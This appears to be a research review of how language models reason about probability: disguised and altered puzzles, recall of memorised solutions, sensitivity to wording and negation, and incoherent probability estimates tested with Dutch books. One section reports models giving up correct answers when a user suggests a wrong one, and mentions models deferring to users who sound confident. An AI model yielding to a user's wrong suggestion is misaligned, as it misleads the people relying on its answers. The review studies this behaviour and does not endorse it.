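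The team tested one model from each of eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without chain-of-thought (here, a reasoning mode at medium effort). Each of the 16 configurations attempted every problem four times.

Average accuracy was 0.96 on the textbook exercises, where nine configurations scored above 0.99, and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones, where GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best at 0.84. Reasoning made little difference to the textbook scores but a large difference to the counterintuitive ones, except for Mistral Large 3.

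The two sets differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, so the gap between 0.96 and 0.59 does not measure memorisation. To measure it, Avena and colleagues compared classic paradoxes with disguised versions. The models were almost perfect on the classics, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. On the disguised versions, their performance was over 20% lower on average. The worst results came from models with reasoning off, such as GLM 5, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.

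The 20% figure could be too low or too high as an estimate of how much performance drops when models can't recall the original puzzle. It is too low in that some of the stronger models recognised the puzzle despite the disguise and said so. It could be too high because a new story can also make a problem harder, which is why the team left its version of the two-envelope paradox out of the comparison. The team reports no other exclusion, so the average probably includes an altered problem among the disguised ones, a Monty Hall variant whose correct answer is the reverse of the classic one.

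With only 20 problems, each is worth five percentage points, and a few have debatable answers. In one, a man steals two plants at random from a greenhouse with 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees that one of the two is a petunia. The answer key gives the probability that both are petunias as 1/2. This is correct if Bob glimpsed one of the two plants at random. If he learned only that at least one was a petunia, the answer is 1/3, and the wording allows either reading. *Formulation of probability theory problem with subtle condition* (2024) makes the same point about the related two-child problem, whose answer depends on the sampling procedure.

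The two-envelope item has a similar flaw. Alice finds 8 million in one envelope and may swap it for another that holds either half or twice as much. The answer key gives the expected value of swapping as 8.06 million, but the published solution assumes that prizes come in whole millions, which the problem does not state. If the prize can be any whole number of currency units, the expected value is 8.02 million. If the maximum prize can also be any whole number of units, it is 7.93 million, and swapping loses money on average.

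Other items have long solutions. In one, two people race to find heads under 100 cups, and the official solution divides the game into four cases and adds up dozens of terms. Avena and colleagues also tried most of the questions in multiple-choice form and found that the models did better, partly because the open-ended form required calculations that the models tended to avoid. So the models lost some of the 41 points because of unfinished arithmetic or a disputed reading, not because a paradox misled them.

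### The golden sheep

In the classic Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The player picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it and offers a switch. Switching wins the car with probability 2/3.

The variant by Avena and colleagues has a car and two sheep. One of the sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to get it back, so the player wants this golden sheep and not the car. The host cannot tell the sheep apart, but the player can. The host opens one of the other doors, choosing at random if both have sheep behind them, and the player sees an ordinary sheep. Bayes' rule then gives:

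| Behind the chosen door | Prior | Likelihood of seeing the ordinary sheep | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If the player has chosen the golden sheep, the host must reveal the ordinary one. If the player has chosen the ordinary sheep, it stays hidden. If the player has chosen the car, the host reveals either sheep with equal probability. Keeping the door therefore wins with probability 2/3, and switching wins with probability 1/3.

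Once the ordinary sheep is revealed, the two closed doors hide the car and the golden sheep. As in the classic puzzle, the car is behind the other door with probability 2/3, so the golden sheep is behind the player's own door with the same probability.

Several models answered "switch", and Avena and colleagues suggest that they were reciting the classic solution. If so, the models correctly recalled that switching makes winning the car more likely, but missed that the player no longer wanted the car. One item with three possible answers cannot prove this, since a model could also reach "switch" by miscalculating.

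### Altered puzzles with a control

Larger tests of altered puzzles have mostly used logic puzzles and riddles instead of probability problems. The most useful test is in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* by Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), who made small edits to 97 famous puzzles so that the answers became obvious.

One puzzle concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They cannot, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colour counts by 0 or 3. For only one colour to remain, the other two counts must both reach zero, so two of the starting counts would have to differ by a multiple of 3, and none do. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so they can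 all become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one.

OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes" to the edited version, but it adapted the argument from the hard puzzle and never mentioned the pairing. Malek and colleagues found leftovers from the original puzzle or its solution in 38 of o1's 97 answers, 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 76 of GPT-4o's. All ten models in this comparison scored lower on the easy versions than on the originals, by between 13 points (o3) and 62 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro).

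A low score on an edited puzzle could mean that the model cannot solve the easy problem at all. To rule this out, the team gave 64 of the edited puzzles new stories. The chameleons, for example, became supporters of three football clubs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on this subset.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered puzzle in a new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
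| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

The last two columns use problems with the same logic, so the difference between them is the best estimate of how much resemblance to a famous puzzle hurts performance. That difference is 19 points for GPT-4o and 5 for o3. Recall is only part of the trouble, since o1 still failed about 40% of the supposedly obvious problems when they were set in a new story (last column). These scores are not comparable with those for all 97 puzzles, because the grading or the runs must have differed. In that set o3 missed 12 of the famous originals, but here it missed about 17 of only 64.

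*Phantom Recall* by Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) has 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles. The reasoning model o3 solved 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58% and GPT-4o 30%. GPT-4o failed 48 puzzles that o3 solved and solved 3 that o3 failed (McNemar's z = 6.3). Since o3 and GPT-4o are different models, reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Some of the altered puzzles are peculiar. One describes a dog that crosses a river in heavy rain on a hot day without getting its fur wet, and asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

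Reasoning can even lead a model to answer the original puzzle instead of the altered one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without reasoning answered that the population would stay the same. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and produced the usual Fibonacci growth.

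In the most recent study, Fascendini and colleagues gave 30 riddles and 30 altered versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with reasoning off. The models averaged 85% on the original riddles and 51% on the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and Claude Opus 4.6 one of the largest.

The team also tested directly whether the models had memorized the riddles, by giving each model the first 40% of each riddle and asking for the rest word for word. The better the models could reproduce a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved its altered version. This is strong evidence that recall caused many of the errors.

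### Misleading suggestions

A user can also suggest a wrong answer. Avena and colleagues repeated their test with a wrong opinion added after each problem, in three forms, and measured how far each model's accuracy fell from its earlier score.

| Suggestion in the prompt | Average relative loss |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer of the kind people typically give | 11% |
| The same answer with a fallacious argument written by the researchers | 7% |
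| A wrong answer and argument taken from another model | 34% |

A model that scored 0.59 before would score 0.39 after a 34% loss. Every configuration lost accuracy, and reasoning mode did not clearly reduce the loss. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus did well on the original problems but were especially vulnerable to the borrowed errors.

The researchers think the borrowed errors did the most damage because they resemble correct solutions in language, structure and plausibility. Another possible explanation is how the team chose the errors. For each problem, they took the error from the best-performing model that had got it wrong, and other models may have been prone to the same error without any prompting. The borrowed suggestions also differed from the researchers' own in both the wrong answer and the argument for it, so the experiment cannot show which of the two was persuasive. A cleaner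 test would pair the researchers' arguments and the models' arguments with the same wrong answers.

Surprisingly, a wrong answer did less harm when it came with an argument than when it was given alone. This may be because a written argument gives the model a specific step to find fault with, but with 20 problems, a four-point difference could easily be noise.

### Whether the failures rule out reasoning

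Both Jiang et al. and Avena et al. conclude that language models are not yet genuine reasoners. Jiang et al. use a strict standard, under which a genuine reasoner shows no systematic effect of irrelevant changes, and a model that fails in some conditions does not qualify even if it is nearly perfect in others. By this standard, they judge that GPT-4o is not a genuine reasoner, although it answered conjunction problems almost flawlessly after three examples.

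Few people would pass a test of reasoning based on these puzzles. The Linda problem is famous because people get it wrong, and even professional mathematicians have got Monty Hall wrong. *Probability and Ambiguity* (2024) quotes an account of the letters that the puzzle writer Martin Gardner received from mathematicians in 1959, when he published the related three prisoners problem. The columnist Marilyn vos Savant received thousands more letters after she wrote about Monty Hall in 1990. Paul Erdős, one of the twentieth century's great mathematicians, was among those who could not believe that switching helps. An error on a problem designed to mislead is therefore weak evidence that a person or model cannot reason.

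The models did better on the real riddles than on the altered ones, but the 100 adults tested by Fascendini and colleagues showed the reverse pattern, scoring 51% on the real riddles and 81% on the altered ones. However, the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, while most of the riddles were probably in the models' training data. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often a person who knows the cowboy riddle by heart would say "the horse is called Friday" without noticing the Monday.

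Failures of this kind also occur on questions that are not famous puzzles. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) wrote a simple one: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was almost always right for one choice of N and M and almost always wrong for another. Models did not have this problem with control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has, so they could parse the text and do the addition. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini did better on the main question, but their accuracy still varied strongly with the numbers.

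The evidence supports the conclusion that familiar wording raises accuracy and that models sometimes give a remembered solution instead of the one the text requires, which is narrower than the conclusion about genuine reasoners. GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 on problems that Avena and colleagues had rewritten or invented to prevent recall, so it is unlikely to have relied on recall alone. They accept that their results do not show a lack of mathematical ability. The newest general-purpose models in these studies, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than the GPT-6 models discussed earlier. The effect was already smaller in o3 than in GPT-4o, so it could be well below 20% in the strongest models of late 2026.

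## The same question in different words

Rewording a puzzle keeps its story, which disguising it would change, and its correct answer, which altering it would change. If the new phrasing really means the same thing, a model's answer should also stay the same. Most rewording experiments use general questions with a right answer. Few use probability questions, and in some of those the new phrasing arguably changes the question.

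### Synonyms and sentence structure

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question several times, varying the vocabulary, sentence structure or tone, and two automatic checks discarded rewordings that seemed to change the meaning. The models always generated the most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness from their answers.

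Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across the rewordings. It reached 23.3% for Qwen3 0.6B on MATH-500 and 23.1% for Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, where that model's accuracy did not change.

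Two wordings can get the same score even when answers change, because gains and losses cancel. If each wording scores 80%, the two may agree on every question or disagree on as many as 40%. If errors under one wording were independent of errors under the other, they would disagree on 32%.

The published rates for Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA show this cancellation. The model got 65 of 385 questions right in the original wording. When scored by its majority result across the rewordings, it lost 22 of those and gained 22 others, so its score was again 65. These 44 questions are about half of the 89 mismatches. In the other 45, the model switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer, which the study counts as different results. The mismatch rate was therefore 23%, but the model gained or lost a correct answer on only about 11% of the questions.

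Larger models were more consistent. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was 14% on SimpleQA, 9% on TruthfulQA, 5% on MATH-500 and 3% on GSM8K. Reasoning mode lowered the Qwen3 models' mismatch rates on average, but not in every case. For Qwen3 8B, it cut the rate on TruthfulQA from 15.7% to 8.0% but raised it on SimpleQA from 16.3% to 20.2%. The model could answer hardly any of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and reasoning cannot supply facts it lacks.

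Some of the rewordings were probably faulty. On GSM8K, human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on only 92% of the pairs they reviewed, and all 13 models lost between 3 and 6 points of average accuracy. Similar losses across models would be expected if a few rewordings had dropped or garbled information. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a second check that rewordings preserved meaning, the GSM8K mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed near 13% for GPT-3.5. Faulty rewordings therefore explain much of the small mismatch in strong models, but almost none of the larger mismatch in weak ones.

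Faulty rewordings matter even more for the study's strictest measure, which requires a correct answer under every wording. GPT-4.1 scored 94% on the original GSM8K questions and 70% by this measure. With eight rewordings per question, if 3% of rewordings were faulty at random, about 22% of the questions would have at least one faulty rewording. The team reports that a substantial gap remained under the stricter filter, but the 70% is best read as a lower limit.

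Changes of layout avoid the problem because they cannot alter the meaning. Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, kept every word and varied only the spacing and capitals of labels such as "Question:". Changing one of these features altered about a tenth of the answers on average, across models from Phi-3.5-mini to GPT-4o. When asked what machines can do that humans cannot, GPT-4o chose "fly", "answering questions" or "perform work" depending on the layout. Three graduate students answered true-or-false questions in all eight layouts. Two were inconsistent on 0% and 1.3% of the questions. The third was inconsistent on 16%, but on 24% when the layout stayed the same, which suggests lapses of attention rather than an effect of layout.

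### Yes-or-no questions

When a question calls for a yes or no, a model may lean towards one of the two words whatever the question is. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) compared four changes to such questions: synonyms, antonyms, phrases that seek agreement, and stronger versions of those phrases. Many of the open and commercial models tested said "yes" more often when the question sought agreement, and antonyms were especially disruptive. Some of these tendencies were present before the models' later training and remained after it. *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found that solved examples in the prompt reduced the effect.

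Replacing a word with its antonym should reverse a yes-or-no answer if the two words leave no middle ground. If the answer to "Is the shop open?" is yes, the answer to "Is the shop closed?" should be no. But probability words often leave a middle ground. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 50% can reasonably answer no to both "Is rain likely?" and "Is rain unlikely?"

Requests for agreement affect models differently. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that adding "right?" to a question lowered agreement by about 7 points on average across 106 models. When the models answered with the letters A and B instead of "yes" and "no", the average drop grew to 11 points, and some of the most agreeable models no longer stood out. The effect for MythoMax shrank from +32 points to +4, so much of its apparent agreement was evidently a bias toward the word "yes". *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring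 Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that newer models resist such requests more, particularly when the user sounds confident.

Ending a question with "right?" also reveals what the user thinks. *Low-Cost Assays* uses choices with no correct answer, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow, so going along with the user is harmless. A model estimating the probability of a war should give the user's hunch much less weight.

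Negation can move answers further than any of this. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) studied how models judge the ordinary meaning of words, as courts must when they interpret a text. Adding a negation word to a question that asked for agreement shifted the share of "covered" judgments by 44 percentage points for one Llama 70B model and 46 for another. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tried five phrasings of the same choice and found a lean towards "no" in English. He warns that "don't you agree" is ambiguous, and the largest test of probability words has the same problem.

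### "Probably" and "might"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests whether 29 models draw the right conclusions from words such as "probably", "might" and "must". Its 14,320 prompts come from 15 templates, 11 of which have a conclusion that follows from the premises. The models answered yes or no, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting where possible.

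In one template, the premises are that Savir will probably be at the party and that Ashwin will probably be at the party. The question for the model is whether both will probably be there. Suppose "probably" means a chance of at least 50%, and each man has a 60% chance of coming. If they decide independently, the chance that both come is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If they avoid each other as far as they can, it is 20%, and if they always go together, it is 60%. The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, so the expected answer is "no".

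A model that says "no" to everything would also get this right. Hasan and colleagues therefore ask each question in a plain form ("Is it true that ...?") and a negated form ("Is it false that ...?"), which reverses the expected answer. They then compute accuracy separately for the questions whose expected answer is "yes" and those whose expected answer is "no". The competence floor is the worse of the two:

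$$\text{floor}=\min\left(\frac{V_{\text{plain}}+I_{\text{neg}}}{2},\ \frac{V_{\text{neg}}+I_{\text{plain}}}{2}\right),$$

where V is accuracy on valid inferences and I on invalid ones. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of 0.5.

| Model | Valid, plain | Valid, negated | Invalid, plain | Invalid, negated | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
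| Gemma 4 31B | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

Qwen3 0.6B shows why the floor is useful. It got 55% of all prompts right, which looks slightly better than chance, but it did this by answering "yes" to nearly everything. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, and the best reached 0.68. Hasan and colleagues conclude that models in general do not make these basic inferences consistently.

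That conclusion is hard to dispute for the small models, but much of the strongest models' poor result comes from the answer key. In the party example, the key lists "yes" as the correct answer to "Is it false that both will probably be there?" Yet the premises allow for the two men always going together, in which case both will probably be there. Since the premises neither support that claim nor rule it out, a careful reasoner could answer "no" to both the plain question and the negated one.

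The same objection applies to three of the benchmark's five question forms. A flawless reasoner who answered "no" to all such questions would score 87% on each of those forms and have an overall floor of only 0.70. Gemma 4 31B scored 85%, 87% and 88% on the three forms. It scored 100% when asked whether drawing the conclusion is valid or invalid, a form for which the answer key is sound. On the plain questions alone, ten models beat chance instead of nine, and the best models have much higher floors, with 0.98 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7.

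The most dramatic result has a similar explanation. Changing "Is it incorrect that ...?" to "Is it not correct that ...?", and "invalid" to "not valid" in the matching questions, cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's pooled accuracy from 79% to 18%. Gemma 4 12B's fell by 64 points, the most of any model. Hasan and colleagues point out that the "not" wording is ambiguous. In everyday English, "Is it not correct that ...?" often means "Isn't it correct that ...?", which reverses every expected answer. On that reading, Sonnet's accuracy rises from 18% to 82% and Gemma's from 14% to 86%. A model answering at random would score about 50% on either reading, so these two models seem to have mostly followed the everyday one.

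Without negation, wording mattered little on average. Accuracy across all models was between 68% and 71% in each of the five plain forms. Changing the activity, for instance from a party to a meeting, changed a typical model's accuracy by about three points.

One change to the premises did have a large effect. In the second version of the party template, Savir will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation, and the question is whether he will probably do both. Qwen3 14B rejected the conclusion every time in the first version and only 4% of the time in the second. Sonnet's rejections fell from 96% to 56%. The two versions have the same formal pattern, but a reader of the second would naturally assume that the presentation is at the event. If it is, Savir has to attend in order to present, so "both" is exactly as probable as the presentation, and accepting the conclusion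 is correct.

### Correct options and incorrect options

In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) used questions with several answer options rather than negating a yes-or-no question. They asked models in one prompt which options were correct and in another which were incorrect. In their example, GPT-4 had to find the largest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000, choosing from 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. It chose 9, the right answer, when asked for the correct options, but listed 9, 10 and 11 when asked for the incorrect ones.

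Ahn and Yin score such a pair by comparing the options the model did not call incorrect (here 7 and 8) with those it called correct (here 9). They measure the overlap with the F1 score, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common, and subtract it from 1 to get the inconsistency score. The example scores 1, the worst possible. If GPT-4 had listed only 10 and 11 as incorrect, 7, 8 and 9 would have remained, and the score would have been 0.5.

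Across three sets of maths and equation problems, GPT-4's inconsistency score averaged 40%, and the averages for the five open models ranged from 60% (Qwen2.5 72B) to 80% (Llama 3 8B). The score is graded, so GPT-4's average doesn't mean that it contradicted itself on 40% of the questions. Incomplete lists of wrong options and empty answers, which the weaker models often gave, also add to the score.

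Rewording the two prompts, for example with "right" in place of "correct", made little difference, so the inconsistency does not depend on one phrase. Ahn and Yin suspect that the models have trouble with negation. Models with higher inconsistency scores also tended to make more errors on a separate negation test (correlation 0.67), though six models are too few to establish a link. An experiment gives better support: adding a sentence that explained what "incorrect options" means reduced GPT-4's inconsistency on one problem set. Showing it the reasoning behind each option also helped.

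These are maths problems, but the design applies directly to probability, since asking which options are incorrect is like asking for the probability that an event does not happen. A conflict between the two answers is therefore a contradiction, whereas the mismatches that Faghih and colleagues found are noise from rewording.

### Medical vocabulary

An early experiment on Bayes' rule changed only the names of the variables. Between May and July 2023, Weisenthal (2024), in *ChatGPT and post-test probability*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 for an example of how to compute the probability of A given B and C. In 20 conversations, it gave a correct formula every time. He then asked for the probability of Covid given a positive test and a cough, which has the same structure:

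$$P(\text{Covid}\mid +,\text{cough})=\frac{P(+\mid\text{Covid},\text{cough})\,P(\text{Covid}\mid\text{cough})}{P(+\mid\text{cough})}.$$

In 10 of 20 conversations, ChatGPT left the cough out of the first term, as if a test were equally sensitive in people with and without symptoms. When the prompt also used the terms "sensitivity", "specificity" and "post-test probability", this happened in 16 of 20. Weisenthal also counted a second error, starting from the probability of Covid in general instead of its probability in people with a cough. This happened in 12 conversations without the added terms and 17 with them. He grants that the second error is a poor clinical choice and not a mistake in probability, because another part of the formula can correct for it.

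Textbooks usually treat sensitivity as a fixed property of a test, and ChatGPT did the same, probably because the question used medical words. The wording with A, B and C gives no reason to make that assumption. It is false for Covid, since Weisenthal cites a study in which rapid tests detected 92.6% of cases with symptoms and 78.6% of those without. The resulting error can still be small. If 20% of people with a cough have Covid and 2% of the others test positive anyway, the probability of Covid after a positive test is 92% with the first sensitivity and 91% with the second.

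GPT-4.1 mini's scores stayed steady in the relabelling test by Pournemat and colleagues, so sensitivity to names may have faded since 2023. However, neither experiment used the strongest models of late 2026.

### From general questions to probabilities

Among these experiments, only Hasan and colleagues' and Weisenthal's tested reasoning about probability, and neither asked for a number. The rest used facts, maths, opinions or the meanings of words. These results make it likely that wording also affects the probabilities a model states, but their percentages can't be used to estimate by how much. A right-or-wrong result changes only when the model switches answers. A probability can move from 3% to 10%, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's did in the war example, while the answer to "Will it happen?" remains "no". Near 50%, a change of one percentage point may change the answer.

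*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) described the same chances to seven models as gains or as losses and asked for advice in high-stakes decisions. A 20% chance of success is an 80% chance of failure, so the advice should not depend on the description. But the advice changed with the description, and by more than it varied when the researchers repeated an identical prompt. The shift was about five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20% as when it was 80%. This shows that wording affects how models use a stated probability, which is different from how they estimate one.

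The other study, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), gives a more reassuring result. It derived probabilities for a set of possible states from the probabilities that models assigned to words. These estimates stayed largely stable under ordinary paraphrases, and relevant evidence moved them in the right direction. But they also changed with the order of the evidence and, slightly, with an irrelevant detail.

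That study checked the response to evidence because a model that always answered "50%" would pass any test of stability. Some changes of wording should change the answer. Jhang built pairs of prompts that present the same information once as something the reader has learned and once as something that "someone said". Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50%, and the information is true with probability 90% if the hypothesis holds and 10% if it does not. Learning the information as a fact raises the hypothesis's probability to 90%. Suppose also that the speaker asserts the information 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The speaker would then assert it with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% if the hypothesis holds and 26% if it does not, so hearing the assertion raises the hypothesis's probability only to 74%. A model that answered 90% to both prompts would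 be consistent but wrong about the second.

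## Whether separate answers obey the rules of probability

Nobody can score an election forecast until the votes are counted, but an observer who knows nothing about the election can still find some errors in it. If a model gives 60% to one result and 50% to the only alternative, at least one of the numbers is wrong. The true probabilities add up to 100%, so the two errors total at least 10 percentage points.

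In a coherence check, researchers ask a model several logically related questions, usually in separate conversations, and test whether the answers obey the rules of probability. Unlike rewording tests, most of these checks ask about different events, such as "rain" and "rain and cold weather".

### Identities that should equal zero

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran one of the first systematic tests. They gave 24 pairs of events to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. Half the pairs concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, and the rest concerned politics, technology and the economy. For each pair of events, A and B, the models gave separate probabilities for A, B, both, at least one, and each without the other. The models had to answer with only a number, so they could not write out any reasoning first.

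The researchers combined these answers into sums that must equal zero if the answers are coherent. One of them is

$$Z_1=P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B).$$

If A is rain and B is cold, the first two terms of $P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$ count cold, rainy days twice and other rainy or cold days once. The last two terms subtract the same amounts, so the total is zero. Another identity, $Z_3=P(A)+P(B\text{ without }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$, has two positive terms and only one negative.

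When people's answers are put into identities that should equal zero, the identities with equal numbers of positive and negative terms are close to zero on average. Those with one extra positive term are above zero, and those with two extra are about twice as far above. The four models' answers followed the same pattern, though the larger models' answers deviated less from zero.

Answers that are all pulled towards 50% would produce this pattern. Suppose that 40% of days are rainy, 30% are cold, 20% are both, 50% are at least one of the two, and 10% are cold but dry. A forecaster who moves each number a tenth of the way towards 50% would report 41%, 32%, 23%, 50% and 14%. Z₁ is then 41 + 32 − 23 − 50 = 0 even though three of its four numbers are wrong, so a test that used only Z₁ would miss the distortion. Z₃ is 41 + 14 − 50 = 5 percentage points.

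Zhu and Griffiths also asked the models each question five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, as people's answers do. The scale accounts for some of this, because answers that average 2% cannot spread far without going below zero. Averaging the repeated answers would reduce this variation but not the pull towards 50%. Zhu and Griffiths explain both patterns with a theory of sampling, which a later section covers.

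Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, averaged five answers per question and still found many contradictions. They had GPT-4o write claims of uncertain truth, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. They kept 517 claims, each with a negation, a narrower version and a broader version, which they checked by hand. They tested seven models from 2024 or earlier.

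GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the claims, did comparatively well, but its probabilities for a claim and its negation still added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59% of cases, compared with 94% for Llama 3 8B. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt barely changed GPT-4o's result, but the prompt also told the model to reply with only the score, so this was a poor test of whether reasoning helps.

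GPT-4o gave the narrower claim a lower probability than the original in only 66% of cases, and the broader claim a higher one in 74%. These figures overstate its inconsistency, because Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as violations even though probability theory allows them. A model that answers in round numbers will often produce such ties. When the researchers used a weighted average of the five most likely numbers, which rarely gives an exact tie, the figures rose to 76% and 83%. The error rate on negations, which ties don't affect, barely changed.

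*Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a more recent audit by Matta, Naphade and Zou, also found violations between related claims. Models were less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods of improving calibration left such violations unchanged.

### Dutch books

The first section introduced the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a contract pays 1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. A forecaster who gives the event a probability of 0.6 should be willing to pay up to 0.60 for the contract. If exactly one of two events must occur, and the forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the forecaster would pay 1.10 for both contracts and get back only 1, losing 0.10 whichever event occurs. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, an opponent would buy the contracts from the forecaster instead of selling them.

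The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability exactly when no Dutch book exists against it. A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced using those probabilities, that guarantees a loss for whoever accepts them. Searching for one can therefore test all the rules at once.

In 2026, Filbry and colleagues used Dutch books to test Gemini 2.5 Pro at its low reasoning setting, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning, and the older Qwen2.5 32B, which has no reasoning mode. They wrote 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules. Ten scenarios each paired an event with its complement, and ten each phrased an event in two ways. The other ten each asked about six thresholds, such as Nvidia's share price closing below $150, $140 and so on down to $100.

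When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. Some contradictions were large. Gemini estimated a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, a total of 123%. Gemma estimated a 70% chance that Nvidia's stock would close below $150 at least once in 2026 and an 80% chance that it would close below $140, even though any close below $140 is also below $150.

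The violation rates are a poor measure of how serious the problem is. Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation equally, regardless of size, because a bettor can make any sure gain as large as they like by raising the stakes. The answers also varied at random, and a change of one point could break the complement rule. Each model's answers to the threshold questions formed 15 pairs, any of which could be out of order.

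At least one of the questions is also faulty. It treats Elon Musk's removal as Tesla's chief executive before 2027 as the complement of his still holding the job on 1 January 2027. If he resigned before then, neither would be true, so a coherent forecaster's two probabilities could add up to less than 100%.

### Stable beliefs or visible numbers

Filbry and colleagues then asked the related questions in one conversation, with the earlier questions and answers visible. Violations fell for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma. The researchers conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no common representation that lasts from one conversation to the next.

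The results support the first half of that conclusion well, but they don't show that a model has a stable belief, even within one conversation. After giving a Democrat a 50% chance of winning, the model can get the chance of a non-Democrat winning by subtraction, and it could do the same if its first answer had been 20%.

Reversing the order would be a better test. Suppose the model starts with the non-Democrat in a second conversation, gives 55%, and then gives the Democrat 45%. Each conversation is coherent, but the Democrat's chance is 50% in one and 45% in the other. Matching answers in both orders would be evidence of a belief that did not depend on the numbers already visible.

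Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, studied in more detail the effect of asking questions together. They showed models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The four ranges were divided at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events, and they asked about each event in a separate query for 100 stock-date pairs.

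Most of their experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. When they asked it about all 14 events in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared. But a model that writes 14 numbers in a row can adjust the later ones to fit the earlier ones, so this result cannot settle whether its beliefs are stable either. Asking about an event together with its complement also made the answers more coherent. The answers became less coherent than with separate queries when the two events merely overlapped, or when they excluded each other without covering every outcome.

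Random variation was not the main cause of the contradictions between GPT-OSS-120B's answers to different queries. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions of a query 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions improved coherence only modestly.

### The size of a contradiction

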